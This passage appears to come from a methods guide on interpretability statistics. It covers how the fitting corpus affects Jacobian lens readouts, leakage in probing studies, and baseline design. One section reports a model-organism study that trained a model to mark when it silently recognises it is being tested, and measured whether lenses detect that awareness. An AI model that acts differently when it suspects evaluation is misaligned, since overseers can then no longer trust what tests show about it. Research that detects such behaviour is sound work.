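Gurnee and colleagues fit their default lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to a model's training data. They varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses with as few as ten, and that more text improved it modestly. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out certain positions didn't meaningfully improve on the default.

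These tests measured how well the lens recovered known concepts on average. That average can stay the same even if the top token changes for many individual prompts, so a researcher who interprets individual readouts has to check their stability directly.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the lens to models that process images as well as text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they found that the lens's broad pattern of change across layers was the same for different amounts of fitting data. This too is evidence about an overall pattern, not individual readouts.

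Their adaptation also shows that fitting a lens requires choosing how to weight the tokens in the corpus. Image tokens often far outnumber text tokens, so a plain average over positions would mostly describe the effects of image tokens. Huang and Wang averaged within image, text and formatting tokens separately, then gave the three averages equal weight.

### Replications on GPT-2

The lens has done worse on GPT-2. In one public replication, it ranked the model's actual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting GPT-2 small's lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the next token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

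This result is compatible with the original findings, in which the Jacobian lens was also the worst next-token predictor. The replication also tested how well the lens predicted tokens further ahead, which is closer to its purpose, and it did worse there too. But the replication didn't test the main claim, that the lens recovers known intermediate concepts, and it used models with only 124 million and 355 million parameters.

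In a separate replication on GPT-2 medium, the raw lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ, which in effect mixes in the logit lens, improved the predictions at every layer and made them slightly better than the logit lens's at layer 12. The fitting error, measured directly, was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, consistent with the formula above. It was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so by that formula layer 4 would need about 16 times as many texts to reach the same precision.

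Both replications are informal and cover one family of small, old models. They still give good reason to test a fitting recipe on each new model, because omitting early positions mattered a lot on GPT-2 but hardly at all on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Fits on English, Chinese and German text

The clearest evidence that the fitting corpus matters comes from He, Shen and colleagues' *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026). They fitted Jacobian lenses on web text in different languages, applied them to the same activations from 80 prompts, and counted how often the lenses' top tokens differed. For Ministral-3-8B, they fitted two lenses per language, each on a separate sample of 100 texts.

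The table gives the share of prompts whose top tokens differ, then the share for which the same underlying feature contributed most to both top tokens' scores (explained below).

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, pair 1 | 100% / 44% | 85% / 78% | 66% / 76% | 64% / 66% |
| English and Chinese, pair 2 | 100% / 45% | 85% / 76% | 70% / 76% | 65% / 69% |
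| Two English fits | 8% / 96% | 1% / 98% | 1% / 98% | 4% / 99% |
| Two Chinese fits | 10% / 84% | 6% / 95% | 2% / 99% | 5% / 99% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, while refitting a lens on new texts in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts. The within-language figures are rough because each language has only one pair of refits, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

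Factors other than language may contribute to the difference. English and Chinese web pages cover different topics, and 128 tokens may hold more content in one language than in the other. Fitting lenses on translations of the same documents would show how much of the effect comes from language.

For Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues made only one fit per language at each corpus size, so they did not measure sampling error directly. The English and Chinese lenses, fitted on 100 texts each, disagreed on 51–80% of prompts. The English and German lenses, whose tokens share a script, disagreed on 29–80%. Tripling the number of texts should have cut the sampling error by about 40%, but no disagreement rate in either comparison changed by more than 7 percentage points.

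Readouts also depend on the lens method. When fitted on the same English corpus, the Jacobian lens and a ridge regression lens, a relative of the tuned lens, had different top tokens on 49–92% of Qwen prompts. A researcher who changes both the method and the corpus can't tell which one changed the readout.

### What the tokens say about a model's internal language

Researchers have used lenses to ask whether multilingual models "think" in English. According to He and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found English tokens in a model's middle layers while it processed a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that the intermediate computation was in English.

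The language comparison shows that this inference is unwarranted. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English ranked "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the lens fitted on Chinese ranked "伦敦" (London) first from the same activation. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script among the top tokens across layers was Latin for the English fit and Chinese for the Chinese fit. This happened less often with 300 texts, and it didn't happen on control prompts whose answers were digits or names written the same way in both languages.

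A model may still have a preferred internal language. To show that it does, a researcher would need to find the same language whichever corpus the lens was fitted on, or provide evidence from another method.

Different top tokens can express the same concept, as the London example shows. To look for shared content, He and colleagues trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The SAE represents each token's row as a combination of features, which lets them calculate how much each feature adds to a token's score. The same feature contributed most to the scores of "London" and "伦敦".

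Across all tested layers, when the English and Chinese top tokens differed, the two lenses shared a dominant feature in 60–61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. Shared features therefore explain much of the disagreement. At layer 22 of Ministral, however, the top tokens differed on every prompt, and the lenses shared a dominant feature on only 44–45% of prompts.

Comparing the contributions of all the features gives similar results. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98–0.99 between refits within a language on Ministral, about 0.70 between English and Chinese fits on both models, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same type of task. The English and Chinese readouts usually concern related concepts, but they differ by much more than sampling error. The features come from the output matrix, so this analysis shows what the readouts have in common but not whether the model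 uses those features in its computation.

### The vocabulary subset as a facet

Researchers looking for a particular concept often score a chosen set of tokens instead of reading the top-ranked ones. The choice of tokens is another facet, because a colleague might reasonably have picked a different set.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized that someone was testing it. They then tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. For the Jacobian lens, they summed the probabilities of a subset of tokens, took the logarithm and averaged it over layers 24 to 58.

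The table compares two of their readouts, taken just before the model starts reasoning. One scores "fictional" and "simulation" against 100 neutral words, such as "kettle" and "ladder", following Gurnee and colleagues. The other scores a longer list of evaluation words, such as "benchmark" and "graded", against deployment words, such as "customer" and "production". The figures are AUCs, the probability that a random case with the sign scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance.

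| Prompts | "Fictional" and "simulation" against neutral words | Evaluation words against deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The model, activations and lens are the same in both columns, but the gap between 0.531 and 0.717 isn't purely an effect of the words chosen for the concept, because the comparison words changed too. If A is the concept's subset, B is the comparison subset and z_v is the lens's score for token v, the readout at one layer is

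log Σ_(v in A) exp(z_v) − log Σ_(v in B) exp(z_v).

When a score compares token A with token B, the rest of the vocabulary cancels out, so the choice of B matters as much as the choice of A. Scoring "benchmark" against an unrelated word like "kettle" tests whether evaluation appears in the readout at all, while scoring it against "customer" tests whether evaluation is more prominent than deployment.

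The higher figure is also biased upward, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions using the same data that produced the figure. BBH is another problem because its prompts all begin with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657.

Which subset scores higher also depends on the position, and a comparison at only one position would miss this. On EvalAwareBench, just before the reasoning starts, the readout based on evaluation and deployment words scores 0.657, and the one based on "fictional" and "simulation" scores 0.519. Halfway through the reasoning, the "fictional" and "simulation" readout scores higher, at 0.668 to 0.525.

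Readouts also depend on how a word is written and split into tokens. The lens has one direction per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as fragments such as "black". Huang and Wang note that in Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" is one token after a space but two otherwise. They also edited activations with lens directions, replacing one country with another to see whether the model's answers changed to match. In all nine of their models, using related word forms as well as the country's name produced the intended answers more often, and a set of directions chosen by a search algorithm did better still.

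### Crossing corpora, refits, prompts and subsets

To measure these effects together, a researcher can score every prompt with every lens and every vocabulary subset. If the readout is used to distinguish prompts, for example by whether the model recognized a test, the prompts (p) are the objects of measurement. Refits (r) are nested in corpora (c), and vocabulary subsets (w, for words) are crossed with everything else, so the design is p × (r:c) × w.

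A small version might look like this:

| Fitting corpus | Refit | Fitting texts | Subsets | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 1 | English 1–100 | 1–4 | All 80 |
| English web text | 2 | English 101–200 | 1–4 | All 80 |
| Chinese web text | 1 | Chinese 1–100 | 1–4 | All 80 |
| Chinese web text | 2 | Chinese 101–200 | 1–4 | All 80 |
| Computer code | 1 | Code 1–100 | 1–4 | All 80 |
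| Computer code | 2 | Code 101–200 | 1–4 | All 80 |

The steps are:

1. Choose the prompts, positions and layers, run the model once and save its activations, so that every lens receives the same input.
2. Divide each corpus into separate samples of equal size and fit one lens to each, using the same recipe.
3. Draw the vocabulary subsets before looking at any scores.
4. Score all the combinations, which gives 6 × 4 × 80 = 1,920 scores per layer in this example.
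5. Estimate the variance components separately for each layer, because the effect of the corpus can change greatly between layers.

Repeated scores for one cell would be identical, so the residual is the interaction between prompt, refit and subset. In lme4, the model is

```r
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | prompt) + (1 | corpus) + (1 | corpus:refit) +
       (1 | subset) + (1 | prompt:corpus) + (1 | prompt:corpus:refit) +
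       (1 | prompt:subset) + (1 | corpus:subset) +
       (1 | corpus:refit:subset) + (1 | prompt:corpus:subset),
     data = scores, REML = TRUE)
```

If the claim covers only these three corpora, corpus becomes a fixed effect. For a claim about text in general, the relative error variance when ranking prompts is

σ²(δ) = σ²(pc)/n_c + σ²(pr:c)/(n_c n_r) + σ²(pw)/n_w + σ²(pcw)/(n_c n_w) + σ²(prw:c)/(n_c n_r n_w).

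In this invented example, the components are 0.40 for prompts, 0.20 for prompt × corpus, 0.02 for prompt × refit, 0.15 for prompt × subset, 0.05 for prompt × corpus × subset and 0.03 for the residual. The compute estimates in the table are based on the roughly 11 GPU-hours that He and colleagues needed to fit one lens on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Corpora × refits × subsets | Lenses to fit | GPU-hours | Generalizability coefficient |
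|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.47 |
| 1 × 10 × 1 | 10 | 110 | 0.50 |
| 1 × 1 × 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 | 33 | 0.62 |
| 3 × 1 × 4 | 3 | 33 | 0.77 |

Ten refits on one corpus take the most compute and improve reliability the least. Extra subsets take almost no additional compute because they reuse the same lenses. For a claim about only one corpus, the prompt × corpus component counts as signal, and one refit with four subsets would give a coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.59.

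Refits are mainly useful for measuring sampling error. Afterwards, the researcher can average the matrices from one corpus. If the samples are equal in size, this gives the same lens as a single fit on all its texts. Averaging the English and Chinese matrices likewise gives a lens fitted on a mixture of the two corpora, but hides how much the matrices differ.

The fitting corpora should differ in ways that could affect the claim. For claims about evaluation awareness, the relevant difference may be topic rather than language. He et al. suggest keeping the language constant and varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight.

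### Sampling vocabulary subsets

A subset can represent a concept only if the researcher can say which other words would have been acceptable. A good first step is to write a rule for which words count and list every token that meets it, without looking at the lens's output. The rule should cover capital letters, leading spaces and words that split into several tokens. If the fitting corpora are in different languages, the list also needs translations. Otherwise, a lens fitted on Chinese could rank the Chinese word for "test" first and still get a low score.

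Related forms, such as "evaluate", "evaluated" and "evaluation", should stay in one word family because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Donnelly and colleagues' longer list contains many such forms, so it holds far fewer independent words than tokens. The researcher can then divide the families at random into subsets of equal size, balancing common and rare words. Random sets of unrelated tokens serve instead as a baseline (see the next section).

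It's tempting to draw many large subsets from the same list, but subsets that share words also share errors. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of individual families vary independently around the concept's average with variance τ², and a subset's score is the average over its m families. Its error variance is τ²/m. Two subsets with k families in common have a correlation of k/m. If the researcher draws each subset at random from a list of M families, the average correlation is m/M, and the expected variance between subsets is only

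(τ²/m) × (1 − m/M).

When subsets of 30 families are drawn from a list of 40, the variance between subsets is a quarter of the true value, so the readout looks much less sensitive to the choice of words than it is. Averaging more of these subsets can't reduce the error variance below τ²/40, because the list contains only 40 families. Dividing the list into four non-overlapping subsets of ten avoids the underestimate. The variance between them estimates τ²/10, and their average has an error variance of τ²/40.

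These formulas are only approximate for readouts that add up probabilities, because one likely token can dominate the sum. If one token has a probability of 0.10 and nine others have 0.001 each, removing the likely token lowers the logarithm of the total by 2.5, while removing any other lowers it by 0.01. Larger subsets also have higher totals because they contain more tokens. Averaging the tokens' scores avoids both problems, but can miss a concept when only one of its tokens scores high.

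### Reporting a readout that changes with the corpus

When a readout depends on the corpus, the most useful summary is a table with one row per corpus and one column per layer, alongside the disagreement between refits on the same corpus. Readers can then see whether the corpora differ by more than sampling error, which an average over corpora would hide.

The wording of a claim should depend on what stays the same when the fitting corpus changes. If lenses fitted on English and Chinese both rank a word for London first, the researcher can say that the activation supports the concept of London under both fits, but not that the model represents it in English. If the lenses rank words for different concepts first, the claim should name the corpus, as in "a lens fitted on English web text ranks this word first at layer 22". A researcher with only one lens can't tell which case applies, so the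 claim should cover only that lens.

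## Building baselines that account for leakage

Leakage is information that raises a score even when the property the score should measure is absent. For example, if a test set contains near-copies of training items, a probe benefits from them under every seed. More prompts, seeds or corpora make a score more precise, but they can't remove an advantage present in every repetition. To find out how much of a score comes from leakage, a researcher needs a leakage-aware baseline, which receives the same leaked information as the method under test but lacks the claimed property.

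### Kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first, researchers fail to separate training and test data, for example by selecting features on the whole dataset. In the second, a model uses an input it shouldn't have, such as whether a patient takes a drug for high blood pressure when the model is predicting high blood pressure. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases that the claim covers, for example because the same patients appear in training and test sets. The paper's survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page included 648 papers in 30 fields.

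The same problems affect evaluations and interpretability studies.

| Route | Example | Split or baseline that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Related items in training and test sets | Ten statements made from one template | Grouped split |
| Answer present in the input text | Toxic prompts that contain slurs | Text-only classifier |
| Layers or features chosen on test data | The best of 10,000 SAE features | Nested cross-validation, shuffled labels |
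| Overlap between fitting and test text | A lens fitted on documents that also supply test prompts | Refit without those documents |
| Memorized benchmarks | Test questions in a model's training data | Questions written after training |

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of leakage by running a clean and a leaky analysis on each of 2,047 datasets, with the same data splits and seed. Rescaling with averages computed from all the data, a mistake that textbooks often warn about, raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.040, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. Training on copies of test items could raise it by more than 0.07.

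These figures come from tables with a median of 18 columns and about 1,900 rows. A probe may have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred examples, so the same mistakes could matter more. Roth found that selecting features on all the data had almost no effect in typical tables, but led to an average increase of 0.018 in tables with more than one column for every ten rows.

### Related items in training and test sets

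Suppose a researcher writes 100 templates and fills each with ten different names, which gives 1,000 statements. A random 80/20 split puts 200 of them in the test set. On average, 7.2 of the nine other statements from a test item's template are in the training set. The chance that none are is about 1 in 2.3 million, so practically every test item shares a template with a training item.

Now suppose half the templates always give true statements and the other half always give false ones. Suppose also that a probe recognizes each template perfectly but detects nothing about truth. The table shows the probe's approximate accuracy.

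| Split | Real labels | Labels shuffled item by item | Labels shuffled template by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Grouped by template | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a random split, the probe's score of 100% looks impressive next to a baseline whose labels are shuffled item by item. But this shuffle gives items from the same template different labels, which removes the leaked information from the baseline. Shuffling by template keeps those labels the same, and the baseline also reaches 100%.

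A grouped split prevents the leak by putting all of a template's items in either the training set or the test set. It also shows how little independent data there is. For an accuracy of 70%, 200 independent test items would give a standard error of 3.2 points. If the probe gets each template's items all right or all wrong, the test set has only 20 independent results, one per template, and the standard error rises to 10.2 points. Five-fold grouped cross-validation lowers this to about 4.6 points by testing each fifth of the templates in turn.

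The effect of a leaky split varies too much for a standard correction. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that categorizes purchases, random splits raised the scores of classifiers trained on word features by 0.8 to 8.6 points. A method that copies the label of the most similar training item gained about twice as much from random splits as a fine-tuned language model did. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes models for errors in their reasoning, keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by at most 0.003.

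A small change in average accuracy can hide a large change in a single category. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize word categories from the rows of a model's unembedding matrix. With a random split, 37% of the test tokens in those categories had another form of the same word in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but it reduced accuracy on one category to chance.

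Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired examples with nearly identical text and opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at one layer gave test items the labels of their training partners, and its accuracy was only 24%. Keeping each pair together raised accuracy to 56%. A researcher choosing a layer by the leaky scores could have rejected a good one.

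Grouped splits control only for the relationships that the researcher has identified. *Refnd* (2026) compared a linear model with a larger model at predicting how well short proteins kill microbes. With a random split, the larger model's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.664, and the linear model's at 0.599. Grouping similar proteins with a commonly used tool narrowed the gap from 0.065 to 0.022, and under a stricter grouping the linear model did slightly better. Even a perfect grouped split can't correct for a flaw that all the templates share, such as the word "not" in every false statement.

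### Answers in the input text

A probe for toxic prompts can score well because many of those prompts contain slurs. The usual check is to compare the probe with a text-only classifier, often a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and phrases and give more weight to those found in few texts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe counts as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a text-only classifier and a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

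A text search is sometimes a sufficient baseline. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) used one for a probe that identifies the source named in a query. The probe worked better on the first layers than on the middle ones, probably because the query contains the name. Other probes that work best on the earliest layers may also be detecting words in the input.

The text-only classifier needs the same labels, splits and tuning as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and about 0.90 with roughly 5,000, so a researcher could make a probe look better by giving the baseline less data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used the same targets, splits and seeds for the probe and the text classifier but left the text classifier's regularization at a default value. The smallest gap between them was 21.6 points,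 so the default setting probably doesn't explain the probe's advantage.

The baseline also needs the same text as the model being probed. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model before and after it reasoned about whether to act. Before the reasoning, the probes were only slightly better than a classifier trained on the prompt, and afterwards they were much better, so the prompt's words alone don't account for the later result. But the reasoning may state the decision outright, and testing that requires a classifier that also reads the reasoning.

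A classifier that counts words can miss meaning that depends on their order or context. *Structured but Silent* (2026) therefore added a stronger text baseline that uses sentence embeddings, and tested both it and the probes on 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer. These queries make it harder to succeed by using superficial cues, but only the cues that the query writers anticipated.

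### Layers and features chosen on test data

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, none related to the property of interest, and each has an independent 50% chance of classifying any test item correctly. On 100 test items, the best feature will be right about 69% of the time. If the researcher reports that feature, the proper baseline is therefore 69% rather than the 50% expected of a feature chosen at random.

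The researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of feature. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, lists above-chance accuracy on random labels as a warning sign of leakage from feature selection. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the feature would give 50% accuracy and hide the leakage.

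Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by using only training data to choose the layer or feature, then testing that choice on held-out items. Why2Speak selected its layers this way. Researchers can also fix the layers in advance, as Donnelly and colleagues did by taking their range from an earlier study of a different model.

Neither method covers choices that a researcher made after seeing earlier results on the same data. If a team rewrites its prompts because the first probe failed, the code can't undo that choice inside each training fold, so the team needs a final test set that nobody has used before. Shuffling the labels removes every relationship between the labels and the text. Beating a shuffled-label baseline therefore shows that the activations predict the labels, but the reason may be the length or topic of the text.

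### Overlap with fitting text and memorized benchmarks

Researchers sometimes fit a tool on the same text that supplies their test prompts. This overlap matters more when the tool can adapt closely to a single text. A Jacobian lens's matrix is an average, so a test prompt contributes 0.1% of the matrix if it is one of 1,000 equally weighted fitting texts, but 10% if it is one of ten. A language model that describes a feature from a passage can repeat details of that passage, so researchers need to score the description on other passages.

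The check for leakage is to refit the tool without any document that appears in the test. Removing only the exact test passages is not enough, because passages from the same document share names and topics. In one experiment, He and colleagues split sampled tokens at random, so tokens from the same 2,048-token block could be in both the training and test data. They report this, but the probe scores from that experiment may be too high.

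Memorized benchmarks are harder to deal with because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found contamination of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering benchmarks, and warns that paraphrased or translated questions can evade the usual filters. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect by adding test items to the training data of models that detect security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11. The models were trained on the data ten times over, so a single exposure among trillions of words might matter less.

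Splitting questions by date gives the clearest test of leakage. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested models on a university entrance exam immediately after its release. But new questions can still resemble old ones, and a lower score than on last year's exam may only mean the new exam is harder. Testing a model whose training ended before both exams would help separate difficulty from memorization.

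### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe finds a property in a model's activations or just learns the task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the probes to predict those tags. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. The control is similar to shuffling labels by template, except that the random labels are assigned to words.

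Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The choice of baseline also affected which layer scored higher. The model's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

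A control task needs this group structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every input gets its own random label, accuracy on new items will be near chance no matter how much the probe can memorize.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching an activation into another run recovers the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often. One control gives all activations at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so position alone doesn't explain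 their success. A probe could still rely on another difference, such as the topic of the problem.

When a probe scores high on a control task, its low selectivity can reflect how easily it can read word identity from the activations, as well as its capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method with 94% accuracy on parts of speech also reached 74% on random tags. The paper's explanation is that the activations identify the word, which is all a probe needs to look up a random tag.

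### Random weights and random directions

Running a probe on a network with random weights shows how much the probe can extract before the model has learned anything. He et al. tested whether a probe could tell which of two people in a short story should receive an object. They balanced the prompts so that both answers occurred with the same words in a different order, so a classifier that only counts words can't beat 50%. Probes scored 93% on the untrained network and 100% on the finished model, so most of the accuracy came from information about word order that even random weights preserve.

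An untrained network baseline doesn't rule out superficial cues that a model learns to amplify during training. A trained network might represent sentence length more clearly than an untrained one, and a probe could use length instead of the intended property.

Random directions are a similar baseline for claims that a particular direction in a model's activations controls its behavior. The simplest approach is to choose a direction uniformly at random, but this baseline is often too weak because activations usually vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction's typical cosine similarity with any given direction is about 1/64.

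If a researcher built the original direction from the difference between two groups of prompts, they can make a better baseline by shuffling the prompts between the groups, recomputing the direction and rescaling it to the same length. This keeps the prompts and the construction method but removes the distinction between the groups. Beating this baseline still doesn't show that the original direction is specific to the claimed concept. A direction for "dishonesty" might work because it makes the model's tone more negative, which a researcher could check by testing a direction for negative tone.

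### Matched random tokens

Suppose that on 18% of prompts, a lens's top ten tokens include at least one word from a 20-word list about evaluation. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, at least one of 20 tokens chosen uniformly at random would appear in the top ten on about 20 × 10/100,000 = 0.2% of prompts. Words from the list seem to appear 90 times as often as chance would predict.

Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare words, fragments or symbols that hardly ever rank highly. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that lens readouts from early layers favor common tokens. The prompts may also share a topic with the listed words. Suppose the list appears on 18% of prompts, while random sets matched to it for frequency and topic appear on 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between sets. The list is then (18 − 15)/4 = 0.75 standard deviations above its baseline, and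 if the sets' scores are roughly normal, about 23% of them would score at least as high.

For their word categories, He and colleagues matched tokens on frequency, length, the size of their unembedding rows, and whether they begin with a space, among other properties. They drew 20 matched sets per category. The usual p-value from such draws is

p = (1 + number of sets that score at least as high)/(1 + number of sets),

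so with 20 sets it can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. A researcher needs at least 99 sets to reach 0.01.

The baseline must also use the same matching rule as the real list. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) counts a token as a hit if it contains a listed word, so "selfish" would count as a hit for "fish". Short words match more easily under this rule, and the random sets should have the same advantage.

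Matched sets still differ in every unmatched property, such as how many meanings the words have. The quality of a topic match also depends on how well the researcher defines the topic.

### The baseline's own variance

The 15% is an average, and individual matched sets typically score between 11% and 19%. This variation comes from which words are in a set and how well they suit these prompts, and the same kinds of luck affect the real list's score.

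A common mistake is to treat the baseline as a single known number. With 100 matched sets, the standard error of their average is 4/√100 = 0.4 points, and dividing the 3-point difference by this gives 7.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But 0.4 describes how precisely the researcher knows the average of the matched sets. It doesn't describe how far one set can be from that average. If s is the standard deviation between matched sets and B is the number of sets, the standard error of the difference between one list and the average is

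s × √(1 + 1/B).

For 100 sets, this is 4.02 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to 11 points. The interval assumes that other acceptable lists for the concept would vary as much as the matched sets.

If the claim covers only these 20 words, the list is fixed and the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the prompts. For each prompt, the researcher scores the list 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts the share of matched sets that appear. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.35 for these differences, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. The list then appears more often than the average matched set, but about a quarter of the matched sets would appear at least as often as the list, so this is weak evidence that the lens has detected the concept.

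### Sharing prompts, seeds and corpora

The researcher should run the baseline on the same prompts, seeds and corpora as the method, so that effects common to both cancel out when their scores are subtracted. If the researcher scores the real list with a lens fitted on web text and the random sets with one fitted on code, the difference includes the effect of the corpus. For a probe and its control, the researcher can use the same folds and seeds and subtract the scores within each pair. The spread of these differences shows how much the probe's advantage varies across folds and seeds.

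The baseline should also be as flexible as the model being tested. Matching their flexibility can reveal an effect as well as remove one. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether people read a word more slowly when a language model settles its prediction of that word in later layers. Adding this measure to a statistical model of reading times adds two coefficients, which slightly worsen predictions on new data if the measure is useless. As a baseline, they shuffled the order of the layers and recomputed the measure, which also adds two coefficients. The average improvement across corpora was not significant when compared with leaving the measure out (p = 0.37), but was significant when compared with the shuffled version (p = 0.016).

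### Putting an interval on the difference

A bootstrap works for most metrics when the claim is about the particular probe, lens or word list in the study:

1. Draw groups of related prompts with replacement until there are as many groups as in the original data.
2. Compute the method's score and the baseline's score on this same sample.
3. Subtract the baseline's score from the method's.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

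The groups matter because related items aren't independent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual answers, and uses the same resampled questions for both sides of a comparison. In the template example, the researcher would resample the 100 templates.

This procedure keeps the trained probe or fitted lens fixed. If the claim should also hold for new seeds or fitting corpora, the researcher has to refit both the method and the baseline under several of them and account for how much the difference between the two varies.

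Cross-validation folds are a poor substitute for independent repetitions because their training sets overlap. Roth found that the common 95% interval, based on the standard error across five folds, had only 55% coverage.

### When the baseline contains the effect

Researchers can also match a baseline so closely that it has the property they are testing for. The matched sets in the evaluation example might contain "exam", "quiz" and "grading". If the model detects that it is being tested, the lens could rank these words highly for the same reason it ranks the real list highly, and part of the 15% would come from the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

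Several baselines of increasing strictness help to locate the problem. Suppose words from the real list appear on 18% of prompts, sets matched only for frequency on 5%, and sets matched for both frequency and topic on 15%. The real list's 13-point lead over the frequency-matched sets supports the claim that the lens favors words from this topic, if that lead is large compared with the variation between those sets. Its 3-point lead over the topic-matched sets gives little support for the narrower claim that the lens favors evaluation over related concepts. The researcher still has to find out whether the topic comes from the prompt's own words or from something the model inferred.

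The right match for a baseline depends on the claim. In another analysis, Riccio and Maturo predicted reading times from the model's surprisal at every layer, a measure of how unlikely a word is according to the model. This improved predictions (p = 0.047), but not significantly more than the same analysis with the layers shuffled (p = 0.14). Shuffling doesn't change a word's average surprisal across layers, which predicts reading times by itself. The shuffled version is therefore a suitable baseline for a claim that the order of the layers matters, but it includes part of the effect if the claim is that the intermediate layers contain useful information.

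Text-only classifiers have the same problem in an extreme form. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could recover anything that a probe finds in the activations. If a large language model reading the prompt detects sarcasm as well as a probe does, the probe may still have found a real representation of sarcasm. A word-counting baseline is more informative because it tests whether the label can be predicted from the words without understanding the sentence.

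Researchers should match a baseline to the features being tested on properties that the claim treats as irrelevant, but not on properties that are part of the effect or result from it. He et al. did this when they tested whether a few features of the unembedding matrix account for a model's answers. They compared these features with random ones that were active about as often, had similar norms and pushed the answer in the same direction. Also matching on the size of the push would have selected random features that matter about as much to the answer, removing the difference the test was meant to detect.

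A positive control tests whether a comparison can still detect an effect. The researcher applies the same method and baseline to a case where the property is known to be present, such as a model trained to have it. The study of self-reports used a positive control when its lens found no words about a hidden behavior in a model's response to neutral prompts. The same lens listed ten relevant tokens among its top 100 when applied to a vector that had to contain the behavior. If a known effect disappears against the matched baseline, the match is too close or the baseline varies too much. In the evaluation example, a list would have to appear on about 22% of prompts to beat 95% of the matched sets, so the comparison would usually miss a real effect of three points.

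## Cases where a weak baseline overstated an effect

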